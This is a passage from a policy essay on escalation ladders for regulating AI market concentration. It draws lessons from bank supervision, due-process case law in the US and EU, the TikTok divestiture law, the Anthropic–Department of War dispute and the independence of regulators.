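Silicon Valley Bank was well capitalised under these rules until it failed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules let it ignore losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity. By the end of 2022 those losses were about $15 billion, almost as much as the bank's entire equity. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so worried customers had good reason to leave. They withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

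A trigger based on growth would have flagged Silicon Valley Bank years earlier. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that the bank's assets grew by 198% between 2019 and 2021, while the median growth among 19 similar banks was 33%. Its high share of uninsured deposits was another warning sign.

Supervisors had noticed problems as early as 2018 but took no enforcement action. They lowered the bank's rating in June 2022 and began preparing an action in August, but had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later. Bank Director's *Expect Examiner Escalation* quotes the Federal Reserve's admission that supervisors kept gathering evidence of weakness and "delayed escalating supervisory action". GAO reports an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $20 billion.

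One reason was that the Federal Reserve's procedures often gave examiners no measurable criteria for when to escalate. GAO recommended adding some, but in August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures. GAO also asked Congress to require triggers based on measures other than capital, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

### Ladders that stop before the top

Several powers over large American banks end in the forced sale of a business. Regulators have rarely got far up any of them.

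| Power | Steps | Furthest known use |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient resolution plan | Notice; tighter requirements or limits on growth; divestiture after two more years | Limits on Wells Fargo, December 2016 to April 2017 |
| "Grave threat" to financial stability | Limits on mergers, products or activities; sale of assets if those are inadequate | None by 2019 |
| Bank group no longer well capitalised or well managed | 180 days to correct the problem; then divestiture | Extensions, with no publicly known divestiture by 2019 |

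The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the resolution-plan ladder. The largest banks must submit plans, often called living wills, for going through bankruptcy without endangering the financial system. If a plan is not credible, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC must tell the bank what is wrong. Under the U.S. Code, every later step is optional and requires both agencies to agree.

In April 2016 the agencies rejected the plans of five banks and gave them until October to correct the problems. Four did, but Wells Fargo left two of its three deficiencies unresolved, so the agencies barred it from setting up international banks or buying any non-bank company (Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions of five systemically important* (2016)). They also announced that the next step would be a cap on some of its assets. The bank corrected its plan, and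 the agencies lifted the restrictions in April 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017).

This is decent evidence that small, clearly announced steps work. But fixing a plan is much cheaper than giving up a profitable business, so Wells Fargo's response is weak evidence of how a company would react to a demand that seriously hurt it.

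The "grave threat" power applies to bank groups with at least $250 billion in assets and to other financial companies that the Federal Reserve supervises. If the Federal Reserve finds that a company poses such a threat and two-thirds of a council of senior regulators agree, it has to act, but it can require a sale of assets only if milder measures are inadequate (U.S. Code). The company can demand a hearing before the Federal Reserve acts.

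The mandatory wording achieves little when it takes effect only after a finding that officials never have to make. In 2012 the campaign group Public Citizen asked regulators to use the power against Bank of America. American Banker's *Fed Unlikely to Define Bank Breakup Authority* reports that Scott Alvarez, the Federal Reserve's top lawyer, said the power was meant for very rare cases. Kress (2019) notes that regulators had used neither this power nor the power to order divestiture over a deficient plan. The financial system was fairly calm in those years, so regulators may have held back simply because no company was a grave threat.

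That explanation doesn't work for the third power in the table. American bank groups may own investment banks and insurers only while they stay well capitalised and well managed. Kress found that between a third and a half of the largest groups failed the management standard in every year from 2009. The Federal Reserve routinely extended the 180-day deadline for meeting it and let them carry on almost as before. Kress thinks the main reason is habit, because after decades of not using the power, the Federal Reserve would face accusations of acting arbitrarily if it suddenly did.

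Officials can also delay creating a ladder. Dodd-Frank required the Federal Reserve to write early-intervention rules for large bank groups, effective January 2012. A second GAO report from 2024, also called *Bank Supervision*, found that the Federal Reserve had never finished them. The Federal Reserve says other rules already serve much of the same purpose.

In *Too Scared to Use*, Zhang (2026) argues that officials will almost never try an untested tool during a panic. Silicon Valley Bank had filed a living will in 2022, but when the bank failed in March 2023, regulators set the planned approach aside, guaranteed all its deposits and created an emergency safety net for the banking system. Swiss regulators also abandoned their plan for Credit Suisse that month. Zhang would extend the resolution rules to somewhat smaller institutions, so that regulators could gain experience when less is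 at stake.

### Which AI figures move first

For AI, the equivalent of bad loans would be any indicator that reveals growing power before market shares do. There are too few AI companies to test such indicators the way GAO tested its own, so the timing in this table is a judgement.

| Indicator | Timing | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chip orders, data-centre construction and power contracts | Leads, often by a year or more | Companies commit to capacity before they can use it |
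| Exclusive contracts and rights to cut off supply | Leads | Rivals and customers feel the effect later |
| Tests of unreleased models | Leads | A model can pull ahead before anyone buys it |
| Computing capacity in use | Roughly current | It shows what a company can do now |
| Model revenue | Lags | Customers take time to adopt a better model |
| Public services that rely on a supplier | Lags | Dependence shows once switching is already hard |

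The five-tier ladder relies mostly on the last three, and its waiting periods add further delay. The authority could use the leading indicators to start its work sooner. Suppose Larkfield already has more than 30% of model revenue and supply, but only 24% of computing. It then orders enough chips to reach 33% in a year. If the authority opened its access inquiry when Larkfield placed the order, it could have the terms ready in ten months, before the chips arrived. The duties should still wait until Larkfield passes 30%, because Larkfield could cancel the order or its rivals could buy as many chips.

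### What could run without a decision

The measures regulators have let run automatically are mostly simple steps a bank can take itself, such as stopping dividends, filing a plan or slowing its growth. The bank surcharge is similar, since it follows almost entirely from a score. Closing a bank is far more severe, but most banks that went through the process were small. Some officials told GAO that large banks with too little capital were more likely to receive help or extra time. This is a bad sign for AI, where the top tiers would apply only to some of the world's largest companies.

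The five-tier ladder already makes disclosure and audits automatic. A temporary ban on acquisitions could also be automatic for a company that has passed the access threshold. Breakup is a poor candidate for an automatic trigger, because officials have repeatedly avoided ordering divestitures even when they had clear authority to do so.

Access duties are the difficult case because the ladder makes them presumptive, and a presumption doesn't help if the authority never finishes its review. Under the 90-day rule, duties written in advance could start on a fixed date unless the authority and a second body both signed a public explanation for waiting. That explanation would expire after 90 days. The legislature would have to put the basic duties in the law, since an agency might never write them. Even then, a government could decline to enforce its own deadline, as the US government did with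 TikTok.

The authority would also need practice. It could begin with a narrow case, such as a company that dominates one type of AI software, and learn how to set a price for access and test its quality. By the time a company like Larkfield reached the access tier, the authority would already have used the power, and the courts would probably have ruled on it.

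## How much of the ladder the law allows to be automatic

If access duties started on a date written into law, Larkfield would ask a court to stop them. Its chances would depend largely on how severe the duties were, because in both the United States and the European Union, a government owes a company more procedure when a measure is more severe. A legislature can make every large developer file a yearly report without hearing from any of them first. Before forcing one developer to sell a business, a government has to show the company its evidence, let it answer, give reasons and let a court check them.

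### General rules and findings about one company

Two Supreme Court cases from Denver mark the main boundary in American law between decisions that require individual hearings and those that don't. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged landowners for paving a street according to how much each owner's land benefited, and the Court held that the owners had a right to a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. The Court required no individual hearings, because when a rule affects everyone, people can respond by voting.

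A numerical tier involves both kinds of decision. The rule that companies above 30% must give rivals access is general, so Larkfield has no right to a hearing on whether 30% is the right level. But a finding that Larkfield's share is 31% is about one company, so Larkfield can dispute it.

In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), the Supreme Court let Illinois revoke a truck driver's licence before holding a hearing. The state acted under a rule for anyone with three suspensions in ten years, and its decision followed almost mechanically from traffic convictions that the driver could already have contested. By the same reasoning, an automatic tier based on a company's own audited figures should be fairly safe from legal challenge, since the company would have little to dispute.

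Market shares are harder to defend. Larkfield knows how much computing it uses, but its share also depends on a world total that officials would add up from rivals' confidential filings. The filing office could publish each total and let companies challenge it before anyone calculated a share. Larkfield's outside lawyers and economists could inspect the filings under a duty of confidence. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) mostly avoids this problem because its thresholds are absolute numbers.

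### The three-factor test

The usual American test for how much procedure the government owes comes from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that a man receiving disability benefits had recovered. He argued that he should have had a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake
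- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

The man lost his case. Disability benefits don't depend on financial need, so losing them by mistake would probably hurt less than losing welfare payments. Doctors' reports could settle most of the question on paper. He could also see the agency's evidence, reply in writing, and get a full hearing later, with back payments if he won.

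Put roughly, an extra safeguard is worth having if

reduction in the risk of a mistake × harm from a mistake > cost of the safeguard, including delay

A simple calculation shows why severity matters, though courts don't do it themselves. Suppose a hearing cuts the risk of a mistake from 20% to 10%. If a filing duty imposed by mistake costs a company $1 million, the hearing saves $100,000 on average, which may be less than the hearing costs. If an access duty imposed by mistake costs $500 million, the hearing saves $50 million on average.

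Disclosure and audits can therefore start automatically, with a chance for companies to submit written corrections. Companies should also be able to object before the filing office publishes information that may contain trade secrets, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe compensation if it reveals secrets it had promised to protect.

A waiting period for deals can also start automatically. Large American mergers already face one, which normally lasts 30 days. But refusing a deal requires a finding about that deal.

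Access duties are much more likely to fail the test if companies can't object first. In the earlier example with correlated errors, the three-of-four rule would flag about five ordinary companies for every four dominant ones. At that error rate, even a short rebuttal could prevent a lot of harm. A mistaken breakup does even more damage and is hard to reverse, so a breakup needs a full trial.

### Why a judge released MetLife

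Procedure also includes giving adequate reasons. After the 2008 crisis, Congress let a council of regulators place an insurer under Federal Reserve supervision if the insurer's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The council told MetLife in July 2013 that it was a candidate. Over the next year, the council's staff met with the company 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from it. The council held a hearing in November 2014 and voted nine to one that December to designate MetLife for supervision.

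MetLife sued, and in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cancelled the designation for two reasons. First, the council had promised in published guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress and how its distress would damage the economy, then departed from both promises without saying so. Second, it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The company put the cost at billions of dollars and argued that it could make the company weaker. The government appealed but settled in January 2018.

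This was one trial judge's ruling, so it doesn't bind other courts. It is still a useful warning, because the council lost even though it had given MetLife plenty of opportunity to speak. The council designated the company before the Federal Reserve had written most of the rules that would apply, which made the cost hard to estimate.

A ladder could reduce this risk by putting the threshold and the basic duties in the statute. Legislators would have weighed the costs in advance, so the authority would mainly have to show that a company met the threshold. For discretionary steps, such as setting a price for access, the authority would still have to consider costs and explain any departure from its guidance.

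### Fines that need a jury

A company that ignores an automatic filing duty should face a fine, but American agencies can't always impose a binding one on their own. The Securities and Exchange Commission had used internal proceedings to fine an investment adviser and his firm $300,000 for fraud. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that they had a right to a jury trial, mainly because the fine was meant to punish and deter.

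Two years later the Court let an agency keep a role in penalties. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million for mishandling customers' location data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court upheld the FCC's penalty process by eight votes to one because the order did not bind the company. AT&T could have refused to pay, and the Justice Department would then have had to prove the whole case to a jury. An unpaid order accrues no interest, and the FCC can't hold it against the company in other proceedings.

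A ladder could use the same design, with a preset fine for failing to file a report. The fine would become binding only after a trial. This would work best for clear breaches, which a jury could decide quickly. But the Justice Department could decline to sue, so the fine would do little to deter a company the government sympathised with.

These rulings concern punitive fines, not orders to open a service or sell a business, which judges have traditionally issued without a jury. A levy based on a company's score might also be legally safer than a fine, because the Court has long let officials collect government revenue without a jury. The levy would be harder to defend if legislators designed it as a punishment.

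### Naming companies and taking property

The US Constitution bans bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped the salaries of three named officials whom members of Congress considered subversive.

A law that names a company is a bill of attainder only if it also punishes that company. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 listed the regional Bell companies by name and restricted their entry into some businesses. A federal appeals court upheld such restrictions in 1998 as a way of preventing unfair competition. A ladder with general thresholds is easier to defend, even if only Nvidia now meets one, because other companies could reach that threshold later and Nvidia could fall below it.

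The Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes property. A company forced to sell a division receives the sale price, and shareholders who receive shares in a separated business keep most of its value. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1946 to reject a takings claim against the 1935 holding company law. A very short deadline is legally riskier because buyers who know the company has to sell can offer less. If a $100 billion business sells for $70 billion as a result, the owner has a much better argument for compensation.

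When a company must give others access, the legal question is usually how much it can charge. American regulators can cap the price but must allow a reasonable return. In 2002 the Supreme Court let them base the rent for telephone networks on the cost of an efficient new network instead of what the owners had spent. An order for free access, like the European one on Android, would probably face a serious takings claim in the United States.

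### The TikTok law

Congress has already tried to make a divestiture almost automatic. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, fearing that China's government could use the app to collect data and spread propaganda. Courts blocked a related ban because it exceeded the president's powers, and later talks on a security agreement failed. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that set a deadline for the sale.

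The law named ByteDance and TikTok, so no official had to designate them. For other foreign-controlled apps, the president had to make a finding after giving public notice and reporting to Congress. ByteDance had 270 days to sell. After that, American companies that carried TikTok in an app store or hosted it could be fined up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the fines could in theory reach $850 billion. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying progress towards a sale.

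TikTok claimed that the law was a bill of attainder and took its property without compensation, according to BABL AI's *TikTok Files Lawsuit Challenging American Divestment Bill*. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, rejected TikTok's challenge. On 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court considered only whether the law violated freedom of speech, in *TikTok Inc v Garland* (2025). The government didn't dispute that a sale within 270 days was commercially infeasible, so the Court treated the law as an effective ban. It upheld the law because Congress's goal of keeping Americans' data from China was important and unrelated to speech.

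The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate analysis. An AI developer could argue that its models' answers are speech too. The better precedent for a ladder may be *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), in which the Court upheld a duty on cable companies to carry local television stations, partly because the companies controlled the route into people's homes. The reason for access duties in AI is similar.

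The automatic part worked for a few weeks. President Biden left enforcement to his successor, but Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American app stores without waiting for an order. On 20 January Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. The White House's *Application of Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* explains that the deadline, one day before he took office, had left him no time to assess the security risks or negotiate. The app stores restored TikTok in February, after the attorney general assured them they would not face penalties.

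Four more delays followed, and the last ran until 23 January 2026. The White House's *Executive Order 14352* (2025) also barred the Justice Department from ever penalising companies for what they did in the meantime. Together the delays covered just over a year, about four times the single extension that Congress had allowed.

The sale closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX together hold 45% of the new company, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the 20% legal limit, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*.

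The deal may not meet the law's other main condition, which bars TikTok's American business from cooperating with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm. Two investors in rival companies sued in March, arguing that ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it. The White House says that the new company controls the algorithm and that its security partners will retrain and monitor it. OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department took no public action to investigate violations, although the law required investigations.

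The government replies that the investors sued too late and have no right to bring the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. The case was still pending in November 2026.

The deadline did get ByteDance to give up majority ownership after years of failed negotiations. But the law depended on a single enforcer, and app stores stopped fearing the fines once that enforcer promised not to act. The president also decided whether the sale met the law's conditions. The severe default made delay more tempting, since enforcing it meant taking a popular app away from 170 million people. The television regulator that Ayres and Braithwaite describe had the same problem when its only power was to take a station off the air.

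A milder default would be easier to enforce, and some defaults need no enforcer. Under EU competition law, an agreement that illegally restricts competition is automatically void, so a court will not enforce it against a company that breaks it. A ladder could make exclusive supply clauses void once a cloud company reached the access tier. A developer could then rent computing elsewhere, and the cloud company couldn't win a suit for breach of contract.

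### What the EU requires

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives companies the right to see their file, to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure against them, to receive reasons for the decision and to go to court. In cases about fines, EU judges can reconsider the amount as well as the legality of the decision. In other cases, they check whether the evidence is accurate and complete and supports the conclusion, but leave officials some room for economic judgement.

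The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Menarini v. Italy* (2011) that a competition authority may impose a punitive fine itself if a court can fully review the decision afterwards. An AI authority in Europe could therefore impose a binding fine before defending it in court, which an American authority often could not do.

Measures must also be proportionate, much the same test the CMA must meet in Britain. Legislators can still regulate ownership by a general rule. In 2009 the EU required companies to separate gas and electricity transmission networks from supply businesses, either by selling the network or by following strict rules on independent management. National regulators then had to certify each network operator, so applying the rule still required individual decisions.

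The DMA's presumption lies between a general rule and a full investigation. A company above the thresholds is heard through its notification and any arguments it attaches, a faster route that EU judges accepted in *ByteDance v Commission*. Amazon and Microsoft's cloud services fell below the thresholds, so the European Commission had to let both companies examine the file and reply in writing to its preliminary findings.

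Structural remedies require a further market investigation because earlier breaches don't show which remedy is necessary. Even if a company has broken the rules three times, a clearer order or closer monitoring might fix the problem. The Commission has to tell the company which remedies it is considering, and outsiders can comment. These steps matter most for a forced sale, which a court can't easily undo.

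### When procedure takes too long

Critics of all this procedure argue that a company may become too powerful to control before it ends. Suppose the world's computing capacity doubles every nine months and Larkfield's doubles every six. Larkfield's share then doubles every 18 months:

share after t months = 30% × 2^(t/18)

Larkfield would be at 44% by the end of a ten-month process and at 70% by the end of a 22-month one. Such rapid growth would probably slow down, but a decision based on the original facts could still be badly out of date.

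The argument is strong for temporary measures that keep a situation from getting worse. It is much weaker for breakup, because these measures can allow time for a proper trial first.

The European Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases. In October 2019, less than four months after opening its case against the chipmaker Broadcom, it ordered the company to stop applying exclusivity clauses in contracts with six customers. It had not used this power for 18 years. The DMA gives the Commission a similar power, but only if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious and irreparable damage. A ladder based only on how powerful a company is would need its own provision for interim measures, because a company can keep growing without breaking the law.

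Such an order should mainly preserve existing arrangements, as the five-tier ladder's temporary duty to keep supplying current customers does, and could expire after 90 days. A new customer could get access at a provisional price, then receive a refund or pay the difference once the final decision sets the price.

A standstill order stops a transaction while officials examine it. EU merger law already requires this pause, but Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, bought the cancer-test company Grail in August 2021 before the European Commission had finished its review. The Commission ordered the two companies to stay separate, blocked the deal and fined Illumina €432 million. Illumina separated from Grail in June 2024, partly because of an American case. That September, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had never had jurisdiction over the deal.

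Keeping the companies separate had been easy to reverse, but separating them later was not, and the fine was lifted only after years of litigation. A standstill should therefore apply only to clearly defined deals and expire on a fixed date.

The other way to act quickly is to act first and review the action afterwards. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court let regulators take over a savings association and hold a hearing later. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court let regulators suspend an indicted bank president before a hearing, with a decision due within 90 days of his request for a hearing. The Court allowed both because delay could endanger depositors or confidence in banks.

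AI regulators would have a weaker claim to such powers, since a high market share is not in itself an emergency. Their claim would be stronger if a major supplier were about to cut off hospitals, or if tests showed one laboratory pulling far ahead. Even then, later review works only if the courts can still enforce their decisions, and they might not be able to if a company became entrenched in Stead and Hobbs's sense. This is a good reason to give the authority interim powers before any company gets close to that point.

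### Tier by tier

The table gives a cautious reading for both jurisdictions. It assumes that the legislature has written the thresholds and basic duties into the law.

| Tier | What could be automatic | What the company could dispute | What needs a decision first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | Duty to file by a fixed date | Its revenue figure, in writing; publication of secrets, before it happens | A binding fine, which in the US may need a jury trial |
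| 2. Audit | Duty to hire an independent auditor | Its share and the world total | Any order based on the auditor's findings |
| 3. Mandatory review | Duty to notify, and a waiting period that expires | Whether the law covers the deal | Refusing a deal or one of its terms |
| 4. Access duties | A temporary ban on acquisitions; exclusive supply clauses become void; basic duties start if the company does not rebut the presumption in time | The presumption, through a fast rebuttal before the basic duties start | Prices, data sharing, and interim orders to keep supplying customers |
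| 5. Structural remedy | A deadline for the authority to bring a case or publish its reasons for not doing so | The evidence and the proposed remedy, at a full trial | Any sale or separation |

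## Who would carry out each tier

Whoever carries out each tier needs to understand AI companies and be able to resist pressure from them and from politicians. An agency that knows too little will lose arguments with Larkfield, and one that answers to a politician might burden Larkfield while sparing a rival that supports him.

| Executor | Information | Independence | Speed | Legal power | Best suited to |
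|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical or technical body | Good, if companies must report to it | Depends on who can fire its head | Fast, on a fixed calendar | Collects and publishes; rarely gives orders | Disclosure and audits |
| Competition authority | Good on deals, weaker on models | Moderate | Months for a merger, years for a case | Reviews deals; sometimes sets duties | Review; deciding who owes access |
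| Sector regulator | Best on prices and service quality | At risk of capture | Months, once rules exist | Prices, licences and technical standards | Running access duties |
| Court | Mostly what the parties bring | Strongest | Days for an emergency order, years for a trial | Almost any remedy the law allows | Breakup, and checking the other executors |
| Legislature | Hearings and other bodies' reports | Open to lobbying | Slow | Creates the powers and thresholds | Setting levels and expiry dates |
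| Foreign or international authority | Good only on its own market | Exposed to trade pressure | Varies | Little outside its own market | Access duties at home; shared measurement |

The five-tier ladder puts the competition authority in charge of access duties, but splitting the work between two bodies would probably be better. The competition authority can decide whether Larkfield is powerful enough to owe the duties. Setting prices and testing service quality is continuous work, which suits a specialised regulator. That regulator could be captured, since it might oversee only five companies, all able to offer its best engineers much higher salaries.

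No international body could apply any of the tiers today. A body modelled on the Basel Committee, which has no legal power of its own, could at least agree on how to count the world's computing capacity.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The main worry is that a ladder would let the executive branch reward and punish AI companies. Officials could, for example, clear a friendly company's merger and delay a critic's. If the government is also gaining power through AI, a company that refuses to cooperate is one of the checks on that power. Events in the United States in 2026 are relevant to both concerns.

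In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for either, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance.

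On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it did not, he said, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to comply.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), officials had never before applied that label to an American company. Hegseth's ban would have excluded a contractor just for using Claude in a customer service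 chatbot.

The government's argument is serious because elected leaders are responsible for how the military fights and commanders need tools that will work in a crisis. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. The department said it could no longer trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, citing the company's hostility in the press.

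Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but found that the wider measures unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and that the government should have heard the company before imposing them. She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Anthropic had no access to its models once they were running in national security systems, and the department kept negotiating with the company after the ban.

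The D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation on 25 September by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

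On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

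The dispute supports the worry about punishment, but the government acted without a ladder, using procurement powers it already had. A ladder would add to those powers mainly at the review and access tiers, where officials decide case by case.

The dispute also complicates the case for breakup. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's objections partly because he had other suppliers. If each supplier has an independent 50% chance of refusing a dangerous request, the chance that all of them refuse is 1 in 4 with two suppliers and 1 in 256 with eight. More competition therefore makes companies a weaker check on the government. A single dominant supplier would be a stronger check, but it would give an unelected company the veto that Hegseth objects to.

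### Early access and export controls

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI models. The government's reason for the order is that these models create cybersecurity risks. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that national security agencies must build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where officials and companies can work together to fix software flaws.

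Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market over security concerns. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans as well, probably because it could not check every user's nationality. The models returned on 1 July.

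Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, writes that the big question was whether the administration was singling out Anthropic. Then OpenAI, also under government pressure, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to users whom officials had vetted. OpenAI said it did not want this to become "the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The government's treatment of OpenAI is decent evidence that the June restrictions were at least partly about security, not just a continuation of the quarrel with Anthropic.

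Critics disagree about the remedy. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order created useful mechanisms but should have made them mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objects that the order was already a mandatory approval system in practice. Just Security points out that Congress would have to authorize a mandatory system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the existing system arbitrary and reports that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

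The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare analysis, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether a developer may also share its models with foreign governments. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, who called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and said the government had not hired the experts it needed.

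Secrecy is dangerous here because the government has so much leverage. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, argues that an administration able to hold up a developer's revenue can extract concessions, including ones that restrict speech. For a company of Anthropic's size, a month's delay to a major model is a much stronger threat than the $3 million maximum fine in New York or Illinois, even if the company keeps selling older models.

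Published triggers would reduce this leverage. If the law specified which test result allowed officials to delay a model, and for how long, a company could check whether its rivals had received the same treatment. People who distrust the executive therefore have a good reason to support a ladder. But Congress would also have to limit the older powers, or a president who disliked the ladder's result could use them instead.

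### Who can fire the regulators

Congress used to protect some American regulators from political pressure by limiting the president's power to fire them. The Supreme Court accepted such limits for commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 1935 until 29 June 2026, when it ended them by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, saying that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

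The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who can answer to voters for an agency only if he can remove the people running it. This argument also has merit for AI, because an agency that could split companies without answering to anyone elected would itself be a concentration of power.

The ruling probably applies to any commission that writes binding rules, decides cases itself or sues companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Any body that carries out the upper tiers would need at least one of those powers. On the same day, the Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection from removal without cause because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI agency could not claim.

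The practical change may be smaller than it sounds. Presidents have always been able to fire the attorney general, whose department brought both Google cases. The law firm Weil notes that the White House already had significant influence over the FTC. But commissioners from the other party may no longer be able to object publicly if the agency treats a president's critics more harshly than his friends.

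Congress could still require a supermajority before an agency acts. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would require at least one member of the other party to agree. This would make it harder for the president's party to punish a critic but easier for it to protect a friend, because any two members could block action.

State officials are another option, since a president can't fire them. Seventeen states joined the advertising case against Google. But Congress can override state laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state rules on AI.

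### Separating measurement from action

A body that both calculates Larkfield's share and decides what to do about it can adjust the number to suit the decision. A separate statistical office helps only if its head is protected from being fired over the figures. In August 2025 Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures, which he claimed without evidence were rigged.

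Congress could assign the measuring to its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose head serves a 15-year term and can't be fired by the president. But American law limits what the GAO's measurements could trigger. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law under which the GAO's head determined automatic budget cuts that the president then had to carry out. The Court held that he could not exercise executive power because Congress could remove him.

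An executive agency can issue a figure that binds a company, but the president can fire whoever calculates it. The GAO can publish a figure outside the president's control, though it wouldn't be binding. Congress could avoid this problem by imposing a duty in the law itself on any company above the threshold and letting courts settle disputes about a company's share. Rivals and states could then sue without waiting for an agency, using the GAO's estimate as evidence.

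Separation adds expense and delay. Both bodies need specialists, and each can blame the other for being slow. If Larkfield's share doubled every 18 months, as in the earlier example, a one-month handover at 30% would let it gain another 1.2 percentage points. The acting body also loses some understanding, because analysts who count chips learn details about contracts that don't appear in a published share. Sharing the filings would reduce that loss. Separation seems justified for access duties and breakup, where a manipulated figure could do great harm, but hardly for a duty to file a report.

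### The European Union as executor

The European Commission already has laws with numerical triggers, and no American president can fire its officials. It can base fines on a company's worldwide turnover and set conditions for anyone who wants European customers. The Commission can make Google share European search data, but an order to sell data centres in Texas would mean a confrontation with the American government. It also has few staff for the work. When it proposed the Digital Markets Act in 2020, it planned for about 80 enforcement staff.

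The Commission also runs the EU's trade policy, so the commissioners who approve a fine have to think about tariffs. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes and rules that he considered unfair to American companies. That September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology, reportedly after the trade commissioner's objections delayed the decision by a few days. Trump immediately threatened a trade investigation. In December the US Trade Representative named nine European companies that could face fees or restrictions, including the AI developer Mistral. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped create the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States.

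The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra one-percentage-point tariff on those goods would come to €5.3 billion, about six times the €890 million the Commission fined Google in July 2026. American importers would pay part of it, but carmakers and other companies with no role in the dispute would bear much of the rest.

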